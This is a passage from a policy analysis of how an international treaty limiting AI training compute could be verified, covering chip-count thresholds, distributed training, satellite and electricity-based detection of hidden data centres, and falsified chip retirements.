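Scher and colleagues estimate that the same 16 chips would reach the limit in two years instead of five, because they assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and run at 50 per cent of their rated speed. Their draft treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, so a violator who used them would reach the limit sooner. Officials should probably plan for the shorter time.

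The formula also gives the number of chips needed for a run of a given size. About 80 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 8,000. A government concerned only about the larger run can exempt far more owners from declaring their chips.

### What the proposals say

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, three of which set a threshold for hardware. The lowest is the draft treaty's 16 H100s, which Scher and colleagues kept in the version they presented at a conference in 2026. The second is in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan meant to protect humanity from extinction by AI for at least 20 years. The third is in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

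| Proposal | Hardware threshold | In H100s | Duty above the threshold | Training limit | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at the threshold | Time to reach the proposal's own limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 16 | Declare the cluster and keep it at a monitored site | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 5 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | Obtain a licence | 10^27 FLOP | 9.5 months | 790 years |
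| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | Obtain regular remote permission to go on computing | 10^27 FLOP | 29 days | 79 years |

The licensing threshold for *A Narrow Path* is as reported by Koopmanschap and Barten. Aguirre's threshold applies to chips joined by high-speed links, which would need regular permission from a remote "governor" that receives data on what they are doing, so it is not really a rule about declaring sites. A building full of loosely connected H100s might not trigger it. Koopmanschap and Barten also list a strict limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for Aguirre, but it restricts how fast anyone may run a finished AI, not how large a data centre may be.

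MIRI's threshold of sixteen H100s leaves the least room for error, even though it sounds the strictest. A cluster of that size would need two to five years to break MIRI's training limit, while one just under Miotti's threshold would need centuries to break his.

Small undeclared clusters could also break the MIRI draft's limit on further training of models that existed before the treaty, many of which anyone can download. The limit is 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could exceed in six months, or in about ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' own assumptions. They say the declaration threshold might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, but that would only double these times.

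No cluster threshold could enforce the draft's lowest limit, the 10^22 FLOP above which a run needs inspectors' approval. A single H100 could perform that much computation in under ten months. Scher and colleagues accept that undeclared chips could be used to reach this level, and consider models trained with that much compute harmless so far.

Other readers may find a limit of 16 H100s far too low, and this objection has some force against a treaty that only aims to stop frontier models. The largest training runs known in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would keep 16 H100s busy for some 2,500 years. Even if better algorithms cut the requirement tenfold, a hidden cluster of about 80 H100s would need 50 years to match those runs. But on the estimate of progress that Scher and colleagues use, algorithms would achieve that tenfold cut in about two years, and further progress would shorten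 the 50 years.

### How many owners would have to report

A lower threshold catches violators who work more slowly on smaller clusters, but it also requires many more owners to declare. Nobody has counted AI clusters by size, but two rough measures are available.

One measure is the number of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated how many data centres of all kinds drew more than a given amount of power. Another measure is the stock of chips. Owners other than the seven companies that Epoch AI names held about 4.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Dividing that stock by the threshold gives the maximum number of these owners that could be above it.

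| Threshold (H100e) | Approximate cost in H100s, 2025 | Data centres of all kinds that large | Most owners possible outside the seven largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $310 million | 335 to 1,325 | 450 |
| 1,000 | $31 million | No direct estimate | 4,500 |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 10,000 to 30,000 | 45,000 |
| 16 | $500,000 | No estimate | 280,000 |

Neither measure forecasts how many declarations there would be. Many of the data centres contain no AI chips, though the study probably missed some company-owned sites and Chinese ones. The maximum number of owners would be right only if everyone outside the top seven held exactly the threshold amount. But some neoclouds hold hundreds of thousands of H100e, so the true numbers must be much lower.

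A threshold of 10,000 H100e looks manageable. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and the number of data centres of that size is in the same range. At a threshold of 100 H100e, officials might have to deal with thousands of universities and medium-sized companies, many of which would have no compliance staff. Some would fail to report because they didn't know they had to, and inspectors would waste time on them.

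A cluster of 1,000 H100s could match the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about three months, so there is a strong case for requiring its owner to report it. A cluster of 100 would need 2.4 years, and a cluster of 16 would need 15 years. Lowering the reporting threshold from 100 to 16 H100s would therefore do little to stop a violator working alone at one site with today's algorithms. The case for the lower threshold depends on the possibility that algorithms will improve or that violators will combine several sites.

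A government could reduce the burden by separating declarations from inspections. Owners of 100 H100s might fill in a short form once a year, while inspectors concentrated on sites with 10,000. This wouldn't satisfy MIRI, which wants inspectors at every covered cluster, but it would suit a government that mainly wants to know where its chips are.

Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Countries went on testing underground for decades. An AI agreement could likewise exempt clusters too small to find, which would help get it signed but would not stop the activity in those clusters.

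### Better algorithms make small clusters more capable

Developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three annually. To keep catching the same models, a threshold would have to fall just as quickly:

threshold after t years = original threshold ÷ 3^t

A threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. President Biden's 2023 reporting threshold, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s, would have to fall to 16 by about the end of 2031.

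Recent models need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, around a quarter of the usual estimate for GPT-4, a much weaker model released in March 2023. Comparisons like this can exaggerate progress, because small models often learn from the output of larger ones. Aguirre would count the larger model's training as part of the smaller model's total. That makes sense for a declared run, but a violator who downloads an open model benefits from its training without having to supply the compute.

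Progress may also be slower for a small hidden cluster. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the measured improvement came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that this switch helped large training runs much more than small ones. If they are right, dividing a 16-chip threshold by three every year would be too pessimistic. But average rates leave out sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation required about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

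An agreement can allow for this by making the threshold adjustable. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, for 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of both the United States and China. Each reduction would cover owners who had not previously had to declare their chips, and officials would have to find them. This is why the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Many readers will find that restriction much more objectionable than a chip register, but without it a fixed threshold would gradually become ineffective.

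### Splitting a run among many sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, and each step takes a cluster at most a few seconds. A model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) produces about 10 gigabytes of updates per step, even when they are compressed to 8 bits each. Sending that over a 1-gigabit internet connection takes 80 seconds, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. In low-bandwidth training, each site works on its own copy of the model for perhaps a hundred steps before the sites combine their changes, so waiting takes up only a small part of the total time.

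Prime Intellect, an American start-up, has shown that this works at a modest scale. In late 2024 it trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s, spread across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the level at which the MIRI draft would require inspectors' approval. Each server was half the size of the largest cluster that owners could keep undeclared. In 2025 the company used scattered machines again to make INTELLECT-2, by training an existing 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for good answers. That kind of training suits scattered machines because most of the work is generating answers, which needs little communication.

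Twenty sites with 16 H100s each could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days, if they lost no time to communication. The chips would cost around $10 million. The MIRI definition would treat the sites as a single covered cluster, because it includes any chips networked to work together. It also limits a cluster's memory, partly to make such runs harder. But none of the sites would look like a covered cluster to a visitor, so an inspector would have to discover that the twenty small server rooms were connected.

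Other definitions don't cover this case even as written. The Biden order covered machines in a single data centre with links above 100 gigabits a second. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, warns that developers using scattered machines and slower links might train frontier models without triggering such rules. Aguirre's threshold has the same weakness because it applies only to clusters with fast connections.

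At a larger scale, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers sites with about 5,000 chips. It argues that a ban on large runs would encourage violators to split them across sites, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Twenty such sites with H100s could in principle reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. INTELLECT-1 is weak evidence that they could do so in practice, because a 10^26 FLOP run would be more than 1,500 times as large as INTELLECT-1.

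At declared sites, inspectors could limit the data leaving each group of chips. The *Mechanisms* report gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow connection to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but not to share training updates. This looks like a good safeguard against declared owners secretly pooling their chips, but it does nothing about sites inspectors don't know about.

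### Gaming cards

Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, and Shavit's chip directory would exclude them too. The MIRI draft is broader. Its definition of AI chips may include hardware that was not designed for AI but works well for it, and it measures a cluster by total capacity.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card launched in January 2025 at about $2,000, has 32 gigabytes of memory. It does 16-bit arithmetic at between a fifth and two-fifths of an H100's speed, depending on how one counts. Forty-one of these cards have more memory than 16 H100s, so an animation studio with that many in one building might have to declare them. The 41 cards would cost about $82,000, compared with $500,000 for the H100s.

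The cards are harder to use together because they lack the fast direct links found in data-centre servers. Those links matter less when training needs less communication. Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-bandwidth methods to move some training onto consumer hardware, but they don't estimate how soon.

If computing needs fell threefold a year, one RTX 5090 could do four years from now what takes 16 H100s today. A government would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers or abandon the threshold. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would be possible, and think it would be wrong in any case. Including gaming cards now would add a huge number of owners for a small gain. It would be more sensible to leave individual cards out and ask sellers to report unusually large orders.

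### Which part of enforcement fails first

All three pressures lead to smaller and more numerous clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks to find out which would break down first as this happens. Inspectors must prevent prohibited uses of monitored chips, make sure new chips enter monitored sites, and find existing chips that owners have hidden.

They expect the first task to remain possible at low thresholds because inspectors monitor chips individually, though monitoring more sites costs more. If inspectors can't tell what a site is doing, they can have its power cut off.

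New chips are also relatively easy to control because few companies can make them. As a last resort, governments could halt production at any factory they could not track. A secret factory might be feasible if violators needed only simple chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that it would still be larger and easier to find than the small data centres it supplied.

Finding hidden chips is different because inspectors don't know where to start. Smaller sites employ fewer people, appear in fewer documents and look more like ordinary buildings. Satellite detection, for instance, becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100e. There are also more buildings that could hold a smaller cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that finding hidden chips is the task that will fail first, and that inspectors would then see only the chips that owners chose to show them. They also found that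 the eight proposals pay less attention to this task than to keeping monitored chips under control. Aguirre's plan and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues include none of the detection measures that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

Their ranking is convincing, but they are probably too optimistic about the first two tasks. In the earlier example of a 50,000-chip register, inspectors needed about 150 random checks to notice that 1,000 chips were missing. To be equally sure of noticing that 16 were missing, they would need about 9,000. Smugglers would also find it much easier to divert two servers than two hundred. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that theft in transit becomes easier at low thresholds, but say there is no particular size at which control breaks down. That is true, though a gradual loss of control would still let some small clusters through.

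#### Whether controlling new chips solves the problem

Koopmanschap and Barten are pessimistic, but they suggest a partial solution. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. Nobody can add to the hidden stock afterwards, and its owners can't easily replace chips that fail.

This is a good reason to start controlling new chips early, even if nobody can find all the old ones. How much it helps depends on how fast algorithms improve. If a country hides 100,000 H100s and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year, it will have about 59,000 after five years. If the computing needed for a given task has also fallen threefold each year, those 59,000 can do what would have taken 14 million H100s at the start. Algorithmic progress would have to slow to about 11 per cent a year for the failures to cancel it out.

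Controlling new chips therefore shrinks the hidden stock but does not necessarily make it safer. As with the older chips missing from a register, this matters less to a government concerned only with the most capable models.

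## Whether satellites and power data can reveal a hidden data centre

Nobody can see a chip from orbit, but the equipment that powers and cools chips is large and usually stands outdoors. Chips need cooling because almost all the electricity they use turns into heat. The equipment looks less unusual at smaller sites, which is the main reason Koopmanschap and Barten are pessimistic about finding hidden chips.

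### What shows from outside

A large data centre is easiest to spot while it is being built. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, raise a steel frame, put on a roof, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land every few days, and the images are free to download. At ten metres to a pixel, they show cleared ground and new roofs but not machinery. An analyst needs commercial images at 50 centimetres or better to see machinery, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show where the rows of servers will stand.

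Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. Builders in China often put the substation indoors, as do some in the United Arab Emirates, so an analyst trained on American sites could miss it.

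Thermal cameras can show whether a finished building is running. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its customers can detect the date a data centre goes live. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes flying a thermal drone over a 50-megawatt building in Vineland, New Jersey, which had reportedly started up in October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were installed but cold, so the building was not yet operating. Both companies sell this kind of monitoring, and neither gives an error rate.

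A running data centre may also stay within a narrow temperature range day and night, because its chips work constantly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for this pattern. An analyst would need many images of the same place to see it, and SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that a future group of satellites could provide up to 20 a day. Even then, satellites probably could not tell an AI data centre from any other kind, according to the *Mechanisms* report.

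### How Epoch AI gets from fans to chips

Epoch AI runs the most thorough public survey of AI data centres. Its researchers usually start with a news report, a company announcement or a permit, then look for the site in satellite images. In one case they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

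They then identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas convert the result into electricity:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computers and their network use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

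At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which comes to about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI's model gave results between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values drawn from other evidence about the same sites. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same values, so it may do worse on a new site. Its own analysis suggests that 80 per cent of estimates of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for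 a building of that size.

The last step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of each chip × server and network overhead)

Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power use requires knowing which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers the chip model from the owner's identity and the date the building opened, but an analyst who found a secret site might know neither. The same power could run old A100s or new B200s, and the B200s would supply nearly three times as much computing.

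#### How much of the world's computing power the survey covers

Epoch AI opened its public database in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure from that month, when the survey covered 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 16 September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79.

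Coverage tripled within a year because researchers looked at more sites, so the original 15 per cent was a poor measure of what satellites can detect. The new figure is also a poor measure of how well satellites could reveal a hidden site, because most of the sites are in the United States, where companies announce their plans and local governments publish permits. The researchers have also analysed a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which they estimate has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. So the method can work in China, at least on a large site.

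Epoch AI says it may miss obscure sites, especially those below 100 megawatts, and that together these could hold a significant amount of computing power. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

### Checking announcements at Ajman and Memphis

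The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that also studies nuclear sites by satellite, tested satellite images against what companies had said about two data centres.

One was in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where a company called Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before confirmed this. On 21 April 2025 it said that the building's "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that workers had not finished the foundations. The 18-day gap leaves a little doubt, but later images show the metal frame nearing completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later said it would complete the first phase in December 2026.

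The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. Local campaigners had sent an aircraft to take the photographs, though the Federation thinks the turbines could also have been counted in satellite images. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. The Federation's analyst also noticed a third substation, about as large as one rated at 150 megawatts, and inferred that it had the same capacity. The local utility had announced an additional 150 megawatts for the site.

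This is good evidence that satellites can catch a company exaggerating its progress, but much weaker evidence that they can find a hidden site, because in both cases the analyst knew where to look. The Federation says that satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. Even very large ones may look too generic to identify, and automated detection remains "primarily conceptual".

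### Clymer's classifier and the problem of false alarms

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier, a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. They treat satellite detection as reliable above 10 megawatts.

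The results do not include the number of larger sites Clymer tested. If there were 20, a program that detects only 86 per cent of such sites would have had about a 5 per cent chance of finding them all. The 10-megawatt limit is also approximate. The largest site the program missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the results give no information about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out the false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that the program wrongly flags as data centres. For a search, this matters at least as much as the detection rate. Suppose one hidden data centre stands among 100,000 buildings of roughly the right kind. A program that always detects data centres but wrongly flags 1 per cent of other buildings will flag the hidden site and about 1,000 others, so each flagged building has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being the data centre.

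A figure of 100,000 buildings is not too high, because about 3 per cent of the 5.9 million or so commercial buildings in the United States, or some 177,000, have central chillers. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year, so inspectors would need 50 years to visit 1,000 buildings.

Analysts would study high-resolution images before asking for a visit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent image of this kind costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $2,000 each, images of all 1,000 buildings would cost $2 million, which an intelligence agency could easily afford. If analysts used the images to clear 95 per cent of the innocent buildings, about 50 would remain, and they might clear most of those with electricity records.

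Images and electricity records are only partly independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten argue that they are independent and that combining them therefore narrows the search more than either could alone. A refrigerated warehouse, for example, has large chillers and uses power around the clock, so it could look suspicious on both checks. Each extra check might also wrongly clear the real site. If each of three checks had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the site on the list, it would have only a 73 per cent chance of passing all three.

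### How detectable sites of different sizes are

Koopmanschap and Barten consider four sizes of site, at 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent:

| H100e | Power | Cooling equipment outside | If nobody tries to hide it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | May escape detection |
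| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Hard to tell from other buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | No distinctive feature | No distinctive feature |

The argument for 10,000 depends on a mismatch between the cooling equipment and the building. A site of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of tall towers beside a small building looks odd. Cooling towers of this kind make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a 1-megawatt site won't have them.

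Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single study, Clymer's. They say the study shows that detection is possible at that size, but does not establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public. They also say that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment, and that even 100,000 H100e could not be ruled out with full confidence.

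The 10-megawatt figure could also be too optimistic. Amazon's buildings without visible fans are far above 10 megawatts, and the Federation of American Scientists limits its advice to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. These sources partly describe different tasks. Recognising a data centre in a picture of the right building is much easier than searching a country for it. Ten megawatts is a plausible limit for recognition, but nobody has publicly shown that a search works at that size.

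### How much computing power fits into 10 megawatts

Satellites detect cooling equipment, so their detection limit is a level of power use, measured in megawatts. How much computing power a data centre can have below that limit depends on how much its chips provide per megawatt.

An eight-chip Nvidia H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for the rest of the computing equipment, bringing the total to 1.45 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10 megawatts of IT power would run about 6,900 H100s, fewer than Koopmanschap and Barten assume. Epoch AI's usual overhead factor raises the figure for a B200 from 1 kilowatt to 1.74, so 10 megawatts would run about 5,700 B200s, equal to nearly 13,000 H100e.

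Google's Omaha site provides a check on these figures because it mixes older and newer chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated in September 2026 that the site held 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of IT power. It projects that the site will hold 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028.

| Chips | H100e per megawatt of IT power | H100e in 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 690 | 6,900 |
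| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 840 | 8,400 |
| B200 | 1,260 | 12,600 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 2,290 | 22,900 |

If the 10 megawatts also has to power the cooling, each figure falls by between a sixth and almost a third.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 is therefore fair for today's chips, but it will soon be too low. The 22,900 H100e that might fit into the same power in 2028 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in just over four months, compared with almost ten months for 10,000. The Omaha projection implies that computing power per megawatt grows by about 65 per cent a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a site just too small to detect could do about five times as much each year as the year before.

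A country that relied on less efficient chips would find it somewhat harder to hide a cluster, because the chips would draw more power. Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, generally need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work.

### Data centres under the sea

Some people have suggested that a government could evade a treaty by putting a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a government could train a frontier model there and whether anyone would notice.

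Small underwater data centres already exist. Microsoft ran a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company, Highlander, operates commercial ones off Hainan. But Microsoft's capsule used only 240 kilowatts and contained no AI chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 megawatts, more than 600 times as much. Teague and colleagues imagine dividing such a cluster among 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, which would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

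Such a site would be hard to find once it was running. Ordinary cameras and radar can't detect it through 35 metres of water. In most open coastal waters, its heat would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. In a lake or sheltered inlet, the surface might warm by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees, which a thermal satellite would have a better chance of detecting.

Sound is slightly more promising. The site's transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could detect them from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A country's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometres from its coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside it. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound, so confirming that the source was a data centre would probably require an underwater drone to scan the seabed with sonar.

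Building the site would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that the site would need. These ships carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can detect ships that have switched theirs off. Companies in only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, so analysts could also watch the yards most likely to make the capsules. They would see nothing unusual if the owner had laid the cables before monitoring began.

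Repairs would also be a problem for the owner and might reveal the site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many faults require someone to unplug, clean or replace a part, so the owner would need either many spare connections or frequent visits by ship.

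Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it much easier to use an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. They compare these options only briefly and don't model how easy either would be to detect, but the need for repairs is a strong reason to agree. Monitoring cable ships is worthwhile because it is cheap, but most of the search should be on land.

Sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans at underground sites, and governments already use similar methods to detect tunnelling. Koopmanschap and Barten see this as a way to confirm a suspicion, because the sensors have to be close to the site.

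### Electricity records and informants

A data centre uses a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, while most offices and shops use much less at night. Utilities can look for this high, steady use in their records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends energy monitoring to find unauthorised data centres.

A utility would easily notice a 10-megawatt customer, but many other businesses, including smelters, paper mills and large hospitals, have similar demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A 100-kilowatt site would be one of millions of customers with similar demand in the United States alone. A site with its own power plant might not appear in the utility's records.

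Intercepting communications would probably help less than one might expect, because almost all the data that chips exchange during training stays inside the building.

Suppliers could also provide leads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that the companies selling these components could disclose where they were sent. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes combining weak clues, as banks do to detect money laundering. Its examples include new shell companies, split orders for servers, requests for grid connections and job advertisements. Nobody has tested such a system on hidden data centres, and it would face the same problem of false alarms as a satellite search.

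People who work at a site can report it even if it looks ordinary from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that whistleblower programmes could be effective even if developers split their work among fairly small clusters. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about each site. If each of them had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a site known to 200 people would have an 87 per cent chance of being reported that year, and a site known to five people would have a 5 per cent chance.

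### Which methods need the host country's consent

| Method | What it is best for | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including thermal | Spotting construction and checking large sites | None |
| Aircraft and drones | Closer views of cooling and power equipment | Host country, which controls its airspace |
| Electricity records | Finding large, steady loads | Host country and its utilities |
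| Sensors on land or in coastal waters | Confirming a suspicion | Host country, unless someone places them secretly |
| Foreign suppliers' records | Tracing chips and cooling equipment | The supplier or its government |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Sites that look ordinary from outside | None, though the host may punish them |
| Inspections | Establishing what is in a building | Host country |

No agreement exists yet, so the only methods a government could use against a rival are those that need no consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that a treaty could make satellites more useful if its members promised not to interfere with them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under START.

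The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check what governments have told it and to decide where to send inspectors. Inspectors of AI data centres could do the same at declared sites. If a company declared 20 megawatts of chips at a building with 100 megawatts of cooling, inspectors would have a good reason to visit. They could not rely on images to notice a smaller discrepancy, because with the usual errors in Epoch AI's cooling model, a site declared at 100 megawatts could have another 30 without looking clearly wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors also compare a declared data centre with its building plans, as the nuclear agency does, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

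## Whether chips reported as broken or scrapped are gone

A state that wants secret chips can declare all its chips at first and later falsely report some as scrapped. Retirements are probably the easiest entries in a chip account to falsify. An import leaves records with the seller, the shipper and customs, but the only evidence of a retirement may be the owner's word that a chip broke. The write-off also lowers the recorded total, so inspectors who count fewer chips will see no discrepancy.

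Suppose a state has one million chips and replaces 5 per cent of them each year, writing off 50,000. If a tenth of those still work or can be repaired, 5,000 usable chips leave the count annually. If they are H100s, one year's worth could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run, which the MIRI draft treaty forbids, in about six days. After five years, the 25,000 uncounted chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in just under four months, even though the state's chip accounts had balanced every year. The one-tenth share is only an assumption, and the true share could easily be higher.

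Scher and colleagues' draft counts broken, defective, surplus and otherwise decommissioned chips as functional until the technical body certifies their destruction. Nobody may destroy a chip without oversight, because an owner who had secretly sold one could otherwise claim to have shredded it. Owners also need permission to salvage or resell parts. The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to a future annex.

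Requiring owners to keep retired chips in storage lets inspectors check that the chips still exist. If an owner should have 50,000 retired chips in storage and 5,000 are missing, a random sample of 29 serial numbers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If the owner may simply report that all 50,000 were shredded, inspectors can't check the claim by sampling.

Retiring chips has received little attention elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into about thirty categories. None covers retiring or destroying chips, although the MIRI draft is one of the eight proposals.

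### How often chips fail

Inspectors could question a write-off rate of 5 per cent if they knew how many chips normally die in a year. The best-known figures, from 2024, are for Meta's Llama 3 training run, which was interrupted 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 chips. These figures count interruptions, not dead chips. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers save data, attributes 41 per cent of the interruptions to software and network problems, 30 per cent to GPUs and the links between them, and 17 per cent to memory. Even if every GPU, link and memory fault had killed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 8 per cent of its chips a year.

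*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives newer figures from a job on about 32,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers. Faulty memory caused 23 per cent of the interruptions and faulty processors 7 per cent. Assuming eight GPUs to a server, the same calculation gives about 3 per cent a year.

Many of these chips probably went straight back into use. Lablup, a company that makes software for managing AI clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia B200s. In ten cases the GPU reported an error code. For each of these codes, the Nvidia remedy listed in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) is to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server. Operators also withdrew servers from the job because they were slow or as a precaution, so an owner's log of withdrawn servers would not prove that their chips were broken.

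Restarting doesn't always fix a failure, and estimates of how often it does vary widely. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, cites one study in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and another, of 256 GPUs, in which it fixed 73 per cent. Some of the remaining machines need repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failures at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month, many of which the vendor had to repair. That rate covers all kinds of hardware, and a machine sent away for repair usually comes back.

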